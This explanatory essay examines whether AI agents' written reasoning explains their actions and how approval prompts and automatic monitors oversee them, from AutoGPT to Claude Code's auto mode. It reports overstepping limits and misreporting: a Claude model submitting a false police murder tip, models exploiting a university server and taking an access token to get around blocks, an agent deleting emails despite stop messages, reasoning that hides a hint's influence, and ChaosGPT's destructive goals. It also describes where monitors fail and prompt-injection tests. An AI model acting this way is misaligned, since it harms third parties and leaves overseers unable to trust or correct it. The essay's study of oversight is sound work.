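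*Decoding Auto-GPT* treats these fields as an extended version of ReAct and says that method allows more complex reasoning. That may well be true, but reasoning can improve a choice without fully explaining it. The command also didn't always follow from the thoughts. In LangChain's marathon run, GPT-4 wrote that it had to stop searching, then issued another search.

The "speak" field held a separate summary for the user. No code compared it with the other fields, so a user who relied on it was reading the model's summary of its own stated reasoning.

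### The optimistic case of 2023

Some people thought that agents like these would make advanced AI much easier to oversee. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most detailed argument for this in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. The "language agents" they describe keep their beliefs, goals, plans and observations in English, and a language model uses these to decide what to do. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town where one character spent a day campaigning for election, but they also listed AutoGPT and BabyAGI as language agents.

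They first argued that it is easier to state a goal in English than as a numerical reward. An earlier AI received points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A language agent could simply be told, "Try to win the race". It could also tell means from ends. Another AI, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it had few chests to open, whereas a language agent would understand that it had enough.

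Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's other main argument was that if an agent's goals and plans are English sentences, people or software can read them and stop the agent before it carries out a dangerous plan. They accepted that nobody can read the neural network that writes the plans, but replied that nobody can read a person's neurons either, and we still explain people's actions by their reasons. In the published version, they add that the argument doesn't require agents to have real beliefs or desires, only to behave as if they did.

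They illustrated the effect with an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It multiplies the probabilities that safe AI is hard to build, that AI systems seek power, that people fail to stop them, and that the result is a catastrophe for humanity:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents might cut the first and third numbers to a tenth and the second to a half:

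0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

Milder cuts gave 1.9%. The risk therefore falls 200-fold or only about fivefold, depending on the number assigned to "very substantial". The calculation makes the argument more precise but isn't evidence that it is right.

Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* made a more cautious case, based largely on AutoGPT. Users could write ethical goals such as minimising harm alongside practical ones, and the agent would weigh them in English, where people could inspect its reasoning. Herd called this "an enormous benefit" but not a complete solution, because capable agents would produce more text than anyone could or would read, and that text might not reflect the processing that produced it.

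The argument works better for BabyAGI than for AutoGPT. Editing the first task on BabyAGI's list would change the model's next instruction. AutoGPT's plan was readable, but the model didn't have to follow it.

One of the philosophers' assumptions also doesn't fit AutoGPT. They thought the model inside an agent would find it hard to pursue secret goals, partly because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. But AutoGPT's prompt described the model as an AI that ran businesses autonomously, then listed the commands it could use. Their better reason is that the model doesn't learn during a run, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could find it. Someone would still have to read the memory and understand it.

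A critic named Yum objected in 2024 that an agent that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim concerned only humans losing control of AI, not misusing it. That reply is fair, but it means the 0.05% was not an estimate of the total risk.

### Influences that the text leaves out

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini already knew of an awkward result from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to prompts, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes switched to the suggested answer and wrote reasons for it without mentioning the suggestion.

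The philosophers replied that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes when they tried to repeat the experiment. The first reply is weak because AutoGPT's prompts included the model's own earlier opinions and material from the web, which contains many recommendations. The GPT-4 test was more relevant, but later experiments found the same problem in newer models.

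Those experiments use *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably made the difference, and they check whether the reasoning admits it:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers that credit the hint) / (all switched answers)

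A team at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the team found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of an honest one. When the team trained models in a way that increased their use of hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

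Young then gave 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public. Across 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low scores from 2025 don't apply to every model. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% when the prompt suggested an answer that a user or expert supposedly favoured.

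These percentages depend on how the explanations are classified. Young found that three methods applied to the same explanations gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a model that scores 60% may not be more faithful than one that scores 55%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also questions what the hint test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes explanations that failed the hint test and replaces all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the original reasoning must have contributed to it. This is a good objection to the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. But the explanation still omitted something that changed the answer, which is what an investigator tracing a bad result most needs to know.

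### Editing the thoughts to see if the action changes

Replacing the reasoning is a form of *intervention test*. The researcher keeps the prompt *h* the same, replaces the reasoning *r* with an altered version *r*′, and compares the two actions:

*a*(*h*, *r*) and *a*(*h*, *r*′)

For AutoGPT, this would mean reusing a saved prompt, rewriting the thoughts, and having the model fill in only the command. The thoughts would have no influence on the command if no rewrite ever changed it. Any change would show that they had some influence, though other things might matter too.

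Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one, the model had to work out what percentage of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model then got 6% and picked 4.67% because 6% wasn't one of the options, so the written arithmetic clearly affected its answer.

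On other tasks, the reasoning had little effect on the answer. The researchers also cut explanations short at different points and asked the model for an answer. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that splitting a question into smaller ones made answers depend more on the written reasoning.

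Answering exam questions is different from running commands, so *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents. Each agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work this out from the history, which always stayed in the prompt.

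In one test, the researchers made two copies of a history that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. The model wrote reasoning for each copy, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning between the copies. The table shows how often the agent moved the file.

| Actual state of the file | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked file | 0 | 0 |
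| Locked | Unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Locked file | 2 at most | 2 at most |

Changing the facts in the history while keeping the reasoning fixed had almost no effect on the agents' actions. The agents acted on the reasoning even when the history in the same prompt contradicted it. This is strong evidence that the text just before an action can be one of its causes.

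Correcting a false sentence in an agent's reasoning may not correct its action. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The actions seemed to follow the reasoning's conclusion and plan. Someone who fixed a wrong price in AutoGPT's thoughts but left "buy from this supplier" in place might therefore not change the purchase.

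### Old thoughts in new prompts

Mouseli and Moayedi also compared writing new thoughts before each action with keeping old ones in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rules in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. The rate was about 2% when it reasoned before each action and the scaffold then deleted the reasoning. Keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only another half a percentage point, though it helped more in runs twice as long.

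Notes can also go out of date. In 75 cases, a note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and then a new message announced a switch that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if it could see its notes and in 10 if it couldn't. When it could see its notes and reasoned again before acting, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, an earlier message had also announced a switch of the same file, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. It may have confused the announcements, because labelling each one as a separate event cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a rerun.

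These were small models on a small, artificial task, so AutoGPT's error rates could have been quite different. But its memory search could also retrieve outdated thoughts, because nothing checked whether they were still true.

### Reasons written after the choice

Reasoning can come before an action and still be *post hoc* if the model had, in effect, already settled on the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its action. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a simple maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction.

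The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also stated its choice explicitly. The preference had almost always settled before that statement, usually by several hundred tokens. If someone had interrupted the model shortly before it wrote "So I should go left", it would almost always have gone left anyway, even though that sentence may look like the moment of decision.

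An agent's written reasoning can still affect its action, even though much of it may be written after the model has settled on a choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the direction that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second-choice direction also changed its choice in most cases, though less often when it already strongly preferred another. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases.

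The researchers also asked the model separate questions about the maze. In three examples, it correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction, yet it had chosen to walk into that wall. Correct statements about a situation don't guarantee that the agent will act on them.

### When a model has to reason in writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why written reasoning matters more on some tasks. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so to use a result from a late layer as the starting point for more calculation, it has to write the result as text and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a mere tendency to think out loud.

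Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, people may not understand the text, and it may omit relevant reasoning. For a simple action such as choosing a web search, GPT-4 probably didn't need several sentences of reasoning, so AutoGPT's thoughts could be incomplete without making the command any worse.

AutoGPT's thoughts had another disadvantage, because they came from GPT-4, an ordinary chat model that reasoned when a prompt told it to. Korbak and colleagues point out that this kind of reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. Reasoning models can be under less of this pressure when they reason, because developers may reward only the final answer. Results from reasoning models therefore don't transfer neatly to GPT-4's "thoughts", and may make AutoGPT's thoughts seem more reliable than they were.

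The "speak" field was probably even less informative. Using a simple keyword search, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Final answers are shorter, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that when researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, the models' new reasoning was more informative than their replies. Asking an agent why it did something is therefore a poor substitute for reading what it wrote at the time.

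### More text to read, and more to learn from it

Herd's worry about long transcripts is hard to address by making agents write less, because models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found this in 13 evaluations of *monitorability*, which tested how well a reader, usually another model, could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. In almost every setting, the model's reasoning was much more useful to the reader than its actions and answers alone.

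*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the problem into *legibility*, whether a reader can understand the text, and *coverage*, whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rate both from 0 to 4 and combine them:

score = √(legibility × coverage)

Clear text that omits half the reasoning might score 4 and 2, for an overall score of about 2.8. When the researchers trained a model to reason more briefly, its average score on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training to make the reasoning more informative recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, so some of the trade-off is avoidable.

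Anwar and colleagues attribute the loss to training, which rewards reasoning that helps a model reach a good answer, while a reader may need information that the answer doesn't. Better models won't necessarily fix this. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its large training runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability, but its September 2026 *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, so good behaviour and informative reasoning don't always improve together.

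### How to use an agent's thoughts

Written thoughts are most useful when they reveal a problem. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Such a statement is a good reason to stop an agent and investigate, even if it isn't the whole explanation. Its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model may have left out what mattered.

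Written thoughts can also reveal an agent's confusion before it does damage. When AutoGPT proposed testing its Windows tutorial on a group of users, Piltch could have seen that the agent had no way to recruit them. In Vending-Bench, agents wrote that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't. A reader who knew the delivery times could have corrected the mistake without knowing exactly how the model had made it.

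Reading an agent's written thoughts is not enough to find the cause of an action. In the GPT-4 news run, the model's stated reason for saving a file echoed the fixed prompt's line about short-term memory. To find out whether that line caused the choice, an investigator would have to delete it, repeat the step many times, and count how often the model still saved the file.

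## What did human approval and automatic monitoring achieve?

AutoGPT's approval prompt gave users a chance to stop a mistake, but the screen often showed too little for them to recognise one. People also stop reading when they have to approve one command after another. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands from a coding agent, while an automatic monitor blocked 89% of them. Monitors have improved a great deal since 2023 but still miss things. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false murder tip, and the company took ten weeks to notice.

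### AutoGPT's approval prompt

By default, AutoGPT stopped before every command and waited for the user. The project's front page, *Auto-GPT*, lists the options:

| The user typed | What happened |
|---|---|
| y | AutoGPT ran the command on the screen |
| y -5 (or another number) | AutoGPT ran five commands in a row without asking again |
| n | The program closed |
| Any other text | The text went to the model as feedback, and the command didn't run |

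The second option was riskier than it looked because a user who typed "y -5" approved five commands when only the first had been written. The model wrote each of the others after receiving the result of the previous command.

Feedback was probably the most useful option, because it let the user reject a command and explain why. Piltch, for example, could have used it to reject the imaginary user test of his Windows tutorial. However, feedback was only text added to the prompt. No code made the model follow it, and it could drop out of the history a few steps later.

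*Continuous mode* removed the approval step. *Auto-GPT* described this mode as "NOT recommended" and "potentially dangerous", and warned that it might cause the AI "to run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users who were watching could still stop the program from the keyboard. The same page used continuous mode in its example of how to run AutoGPT in Docker, a tool that separates a program from the rest of the computer. This made some sense because Docker limits how much the program can damage the user's own files, but it doesn't protect other people's websites. A disclaimer at the end of the page made users responsible for any losses, including data loss and the bill from OpenAI.

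The original BabyAGI script had no approval step, but it needed one much less because it could only write text.

### What the user could judge

Before deciding whether to approve a command, AutoGPT's user saw the model's written thoughts, followed by the command's name and arguments. This was enough to catch a search for the wrong product or an unnecessary file.

Other commands were much harder to judge. The arguments of a command to run a Python file contained only the file's name, so a careful user had to open the file and understand the code. For a command to read a web page, the user saw the address and the question to be answered, but not whether the page was accurate or contained instructions aimed at AI agents. The screen also didn't show which memories and old results were in the prompt, so the user couldn't tell whether a price in the model's plan came from a shop or from an earlier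 mistake.

Approving commands one at a time also made it easy to miss problems that built up over many steps. For example, a tenth web search looks as harmless as the first, even if the previous nine found nothing.

Checking every command also took time. At 20 seconds per command, a 50-step run needed about 17 minutes of attention, spread over a longer period in which the user couldn't do much else. Yet Piltch, who had sat through a run of dozens of steps, complained that AutoGPT was too autonomous to be useful. Both problems came from what AutoGPT prompted the user for. It required his approval to write each file of his website but never prompted him for what the company did or how many people worked there. He could approve many small steps but had little say in the decisions that determined whether the website was any good.

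### ChaosGPT

The best-known run in continuous mode was ChaosGPT. In April 2023, an anonymous user gave AutoGPT that name, described it as a destructive, power-hungry AI, and posted a video of the run. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality.

The program began by searching the web for the most destructive weapons. It found articles about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and saved a note about it. It then started a GPT-3.5 helper to research weapons further. The helper refused, and the main model tried to persuade it but failed, then went back to searching by itself. A Twitter account in ChaosGPT's name posted hostile messages about humanity and attracted thousands of followers before Twitter suspended it. AutoGPT had no Twitter command, so the person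 running it had presumably added one or posted the messages by hand.

The user had turned off human approval for the ChaosGPT run, so the agent was limited mainly by its list of commands. It could search the web and save files, which let it read about hydrogen bombs but gave it no way to get one. Its plans were no better than AutoGPT's plans for running a business. The helper refused because of its model's training, but the main model continued. ChaosGPT is therefore weak evidence about what an agent with the same goals and better tools would do. It did show that at least one person would give an agent such goals within weeks of AutoGPT's release, even if only for an audience.

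### A monitor for AutoGPT

AutoGPT's developers wanted to run tests on the open internet every day, too often for a person to approve every step. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues therefore built a monitor to approve the steps instead, which they describe in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023). Three of the paper's eight authors had support from AutoGPT.

The starting data was 1,965 outputs from 422 attempts at 29 tasks, such as finding a fact on a web page or fixing a typo in a program. In a random sample of 100 outputs, one was off-task and none was unsafe. This is only limited reassurance, because the tasks were harmless and the sample was small. If 3% of all the outputs had been unsafe, a sample of 100 would still have contained none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

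The researchers had no real unsafe outputs to test the monitor on, so they wrote 30, along with 27 off-task ones. One of the unsafe outputs sent the user's private SSH key, a login credential, to a website. Another made a partial backup when the task called for a full one. The researchers then replaced 30% of the real outputs with random picks from these 57.

The monitor was a separate call to GPT-3.5, which the scaffold made just before AutoGPT used the internet or the computer's files. The call included the task, the agent's latest and previous replies, its prompt, and the contents of any Python file it was about to run. AutoGPT's users didn't see those file contents when approving a command. GPT-3.5 returned a safety score from 0 to 100, and any score below 68 stopped the run.

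On the test set, the monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs (its *recall*), and 82.1% of its alarms were correct (its *precision*). Precision depends on how common bad outputs are, so it may be different outside the test set.

Suppose the monitor checks 1,000 outputs and 300 are bad, as in the test. It catches 295 of them. For these to make up 82.1% of all alarms, there must be about 64 false alarms among the 700 good outputs, which is a false-alarm rate of about 9%. If *b* is the share of outputs that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

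precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Now suppose only 1% of outputs are bad. Among 1,000 outputs, the monitor catches all or nearly all of the 10 bad ones and raises about 91 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is real. A reviewer will soon get used to dismissing the alarms.

False alarms would also have interrupted many harmless attempts. Attempts in the dataset averaged fewer than five outputs. If false alarms occur independently, the monitor would stop more than a third of harmless attempts of that length and over 99% of harmless 50-step runs.

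The monitor would probably score lower than 98.3% in real use. Each of the 57 handwritten outputs appeared about seven times in the test set on average, and the researchers also drew on them to tune the monitor. Random outputs from other tasks are also often easy to spot. But the researchers counted all the real outputs as good, although about one in a hundred was probably off-task, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

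When Naihin and colleagues removed four worked examples from the monitor's prompt, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the outputs it should have flagged. Precision rose to 90.9% and recall fell to 93.4%. By the same calculation, the false-alarm rate fell from about 9% to 4%, while the share of missed outputs rose from 1.7% to 6.6%.

### How people approve commands in 2026

Much like AutoGPT, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

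Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan contains decisions about what to build and how, and users have opinions and useful knowledge about those decisions. This fits Piltch's experience with AutoGPT, where he could approve every file but had little influence on its contents.

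To test how closely people read approval requests, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught just six that the monitor missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

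The testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A 50-step AutoGPT run would have required about 50 approvals.

These figures probably make human approval look worse than it is in practice. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because it was about to make the monitor the default. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain fully.

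Many users had already stopped approving each command. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. These settings closely resemble "y -N" and continuous mode.

Experienced users seem to supervise less by approving each action and more by interrupting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users let Claude Code run by itself more often but also interrupt it more often. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. The interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Part of that increase may come from the change of method, because a user who reviews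 every command can reject a bad one without interrupting.

### Better monitors

Anthropic's monitor, called *auto mode*, became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. It allows some low-risk actions without a check, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. For most other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before deciding.

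Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about the same as the AutoGPT monitor. With the second check, this fell to 0.4%, but the system missed 17% of the 52 unauthorised actions. The formula from the AutoGPT example gives the share of alarms that would be real:

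| Share of actions that are bad | AutoGPT monitor, 2023 | Anthropic's monitor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 17% |

The comparison is rough, because the researchers tested the monitors on different kinds of bad action, and the 17% miss rate reflects only about nine misses out of 52. Still, far more of the newer monitor's alarms would be worth reading. False alarms also do less harm now. AutoGPT's monitor ended the run, whereas Claude receives the reason for a block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system hands the decision to the user.

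The two monitors also received different inputs. AutoGPT's monitor received the agent's thoughts, and removing the agent's previous reply reduced its precision more than removing any other part of the input. Anthropic leaves out everything the agent writes except its commands, so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's text and the results of its commands made the monitor worse. The results probably differ because Anthropic's monitor also receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands, which provide the context that AutoGPT's monitor had to get from the previous reply.

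This choice makes it harder to trace where an agent's information came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search result or made it up.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had asked for. For instance, a user might write "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not part of it.

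The monitor does worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 ambiguous situations in which the monitor missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many got through because they were edits to project files, which the monitor doesn't check. The test's designers chose unclear cases on purpose, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday use. But leaving file edits unchecked is a real gap, because an edit to a settings file can change what happens on a live website.

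Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without the monitor, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

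### When the rule is only text

An approval rule can fail completely if it exists only in the prompt. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described connecting her email to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. She had told it to suggest messages to delete and to wait for her confirmation before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its history to fit the context window, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued, despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

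AutoGPT's approval prompt was safer in this respect than Yue's rule, which was an instruction to the model and could be lost with part of the history. AutoGPT's scaffold waited for approval before each command, whatever the model's prompt contained, so losing history could not disable the approval step.

### The false police tip

Written rules can also have gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out as part of an automated test.

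On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

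The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". No detective received the tip because a check on the department's own website, probably built to stop junk mail, had marked it as spam.

A human approver might well have caught this sort of action, because the false statement was in plain English and was clearly going to the police. But no one watches an automated test of random web pages, and anyone who did would have clicked through a long series of harmless requests first.

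Other cases in the report would have been harder to judge. In one, a model couldn't reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the cases were a form of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This habit is worrying when a monitor blocks an action and then lets the model look for another way. Anthropic tells the model to find a safer route and not to evade the block, but that instruction depends on the model being able to tell the two apart.

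Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic's report mentions only that it was briefed. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested on them. This test was necessary but easy to pass, because the developers already knew what the tools had to find.

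### Searching for rare events

A company can also search its records for past incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how difficult this was. In four security tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

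Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search had left out a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that group in August while preparing records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

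There were about 2.3 million selected transcripts for every incident. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the best in the table above, a reviewer would wrongly flag about 37,000 of the selected transcripts, leaving people with a lot to read. Using Claude made the search possible, but it meant relying on a Claude model to recognise bad behaviour by other Claude models. The first search failed because nobody had included the right files.

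Anthropic has since moved some of this checking to the time when the model acts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person reviews a few serious cases, whereas AutoGPT's user had to review everything.

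### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think people should always stay in control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then whether the program should continue. At the highest level, it can write and run new code without constraints set by people. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that the highest level has no clear benefit to justify them.

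On this scale, AutoGPT in continuous mode was at or near the top, since it could write a Python file and run it without anyone's approval. The original BabyAGI was lower because its model decided the next task but couldn't run anything.

One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers checked other systems, which had detected nothing, and concluded that the computers were wrong. This is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of decisions that can't be undone, but it also shows that those people need a source of information separate from the system they are checking. AutoGPT's user had to judge the model's command mostly from the model's own account of it.

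The main argument against requiring approval is that it removes much of an agent's value. Naihin and colleagues write that human approval partly "defeats the purpose of autonomous agents, leading to decision bottlenecks", and that most valuable tasks involve some irreversible steps. An assistant that can draft an email but never send it leaves its user with part of the work. They still wanted agents to be checked, through better monitors and permission systems that rule out the most harmful actions.

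A different objection, based on Anthropic's data, is that a person in the loop may provide very little control. Late in a session, paid testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. If people catch so few, a rule that someone must click "approve" mostly determines who gets the blame. This is an argument against that kind of approval, not against human control in general. In everyday use, people rejected 39% of Claude's plans, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

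The two sides disagree less than the title of Mitchell's paper suggests. An agent in auto mode writes and runs code without asking, but within limits that people have set, so it isn't fully autonomous by her definition. They disagree about whether people can set good enough limits in advance. The false police tip supports Mitchell's view, because Anthropic had written a sensible list of forbidden actions and the model took one that wasn't on it. The experiment with 1,053 testers is evidence against relying on human approval instead.

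Most of the evidence for the new monitors also comes from the company that sells them. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for AI standards who now works at the oversight lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying they underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".
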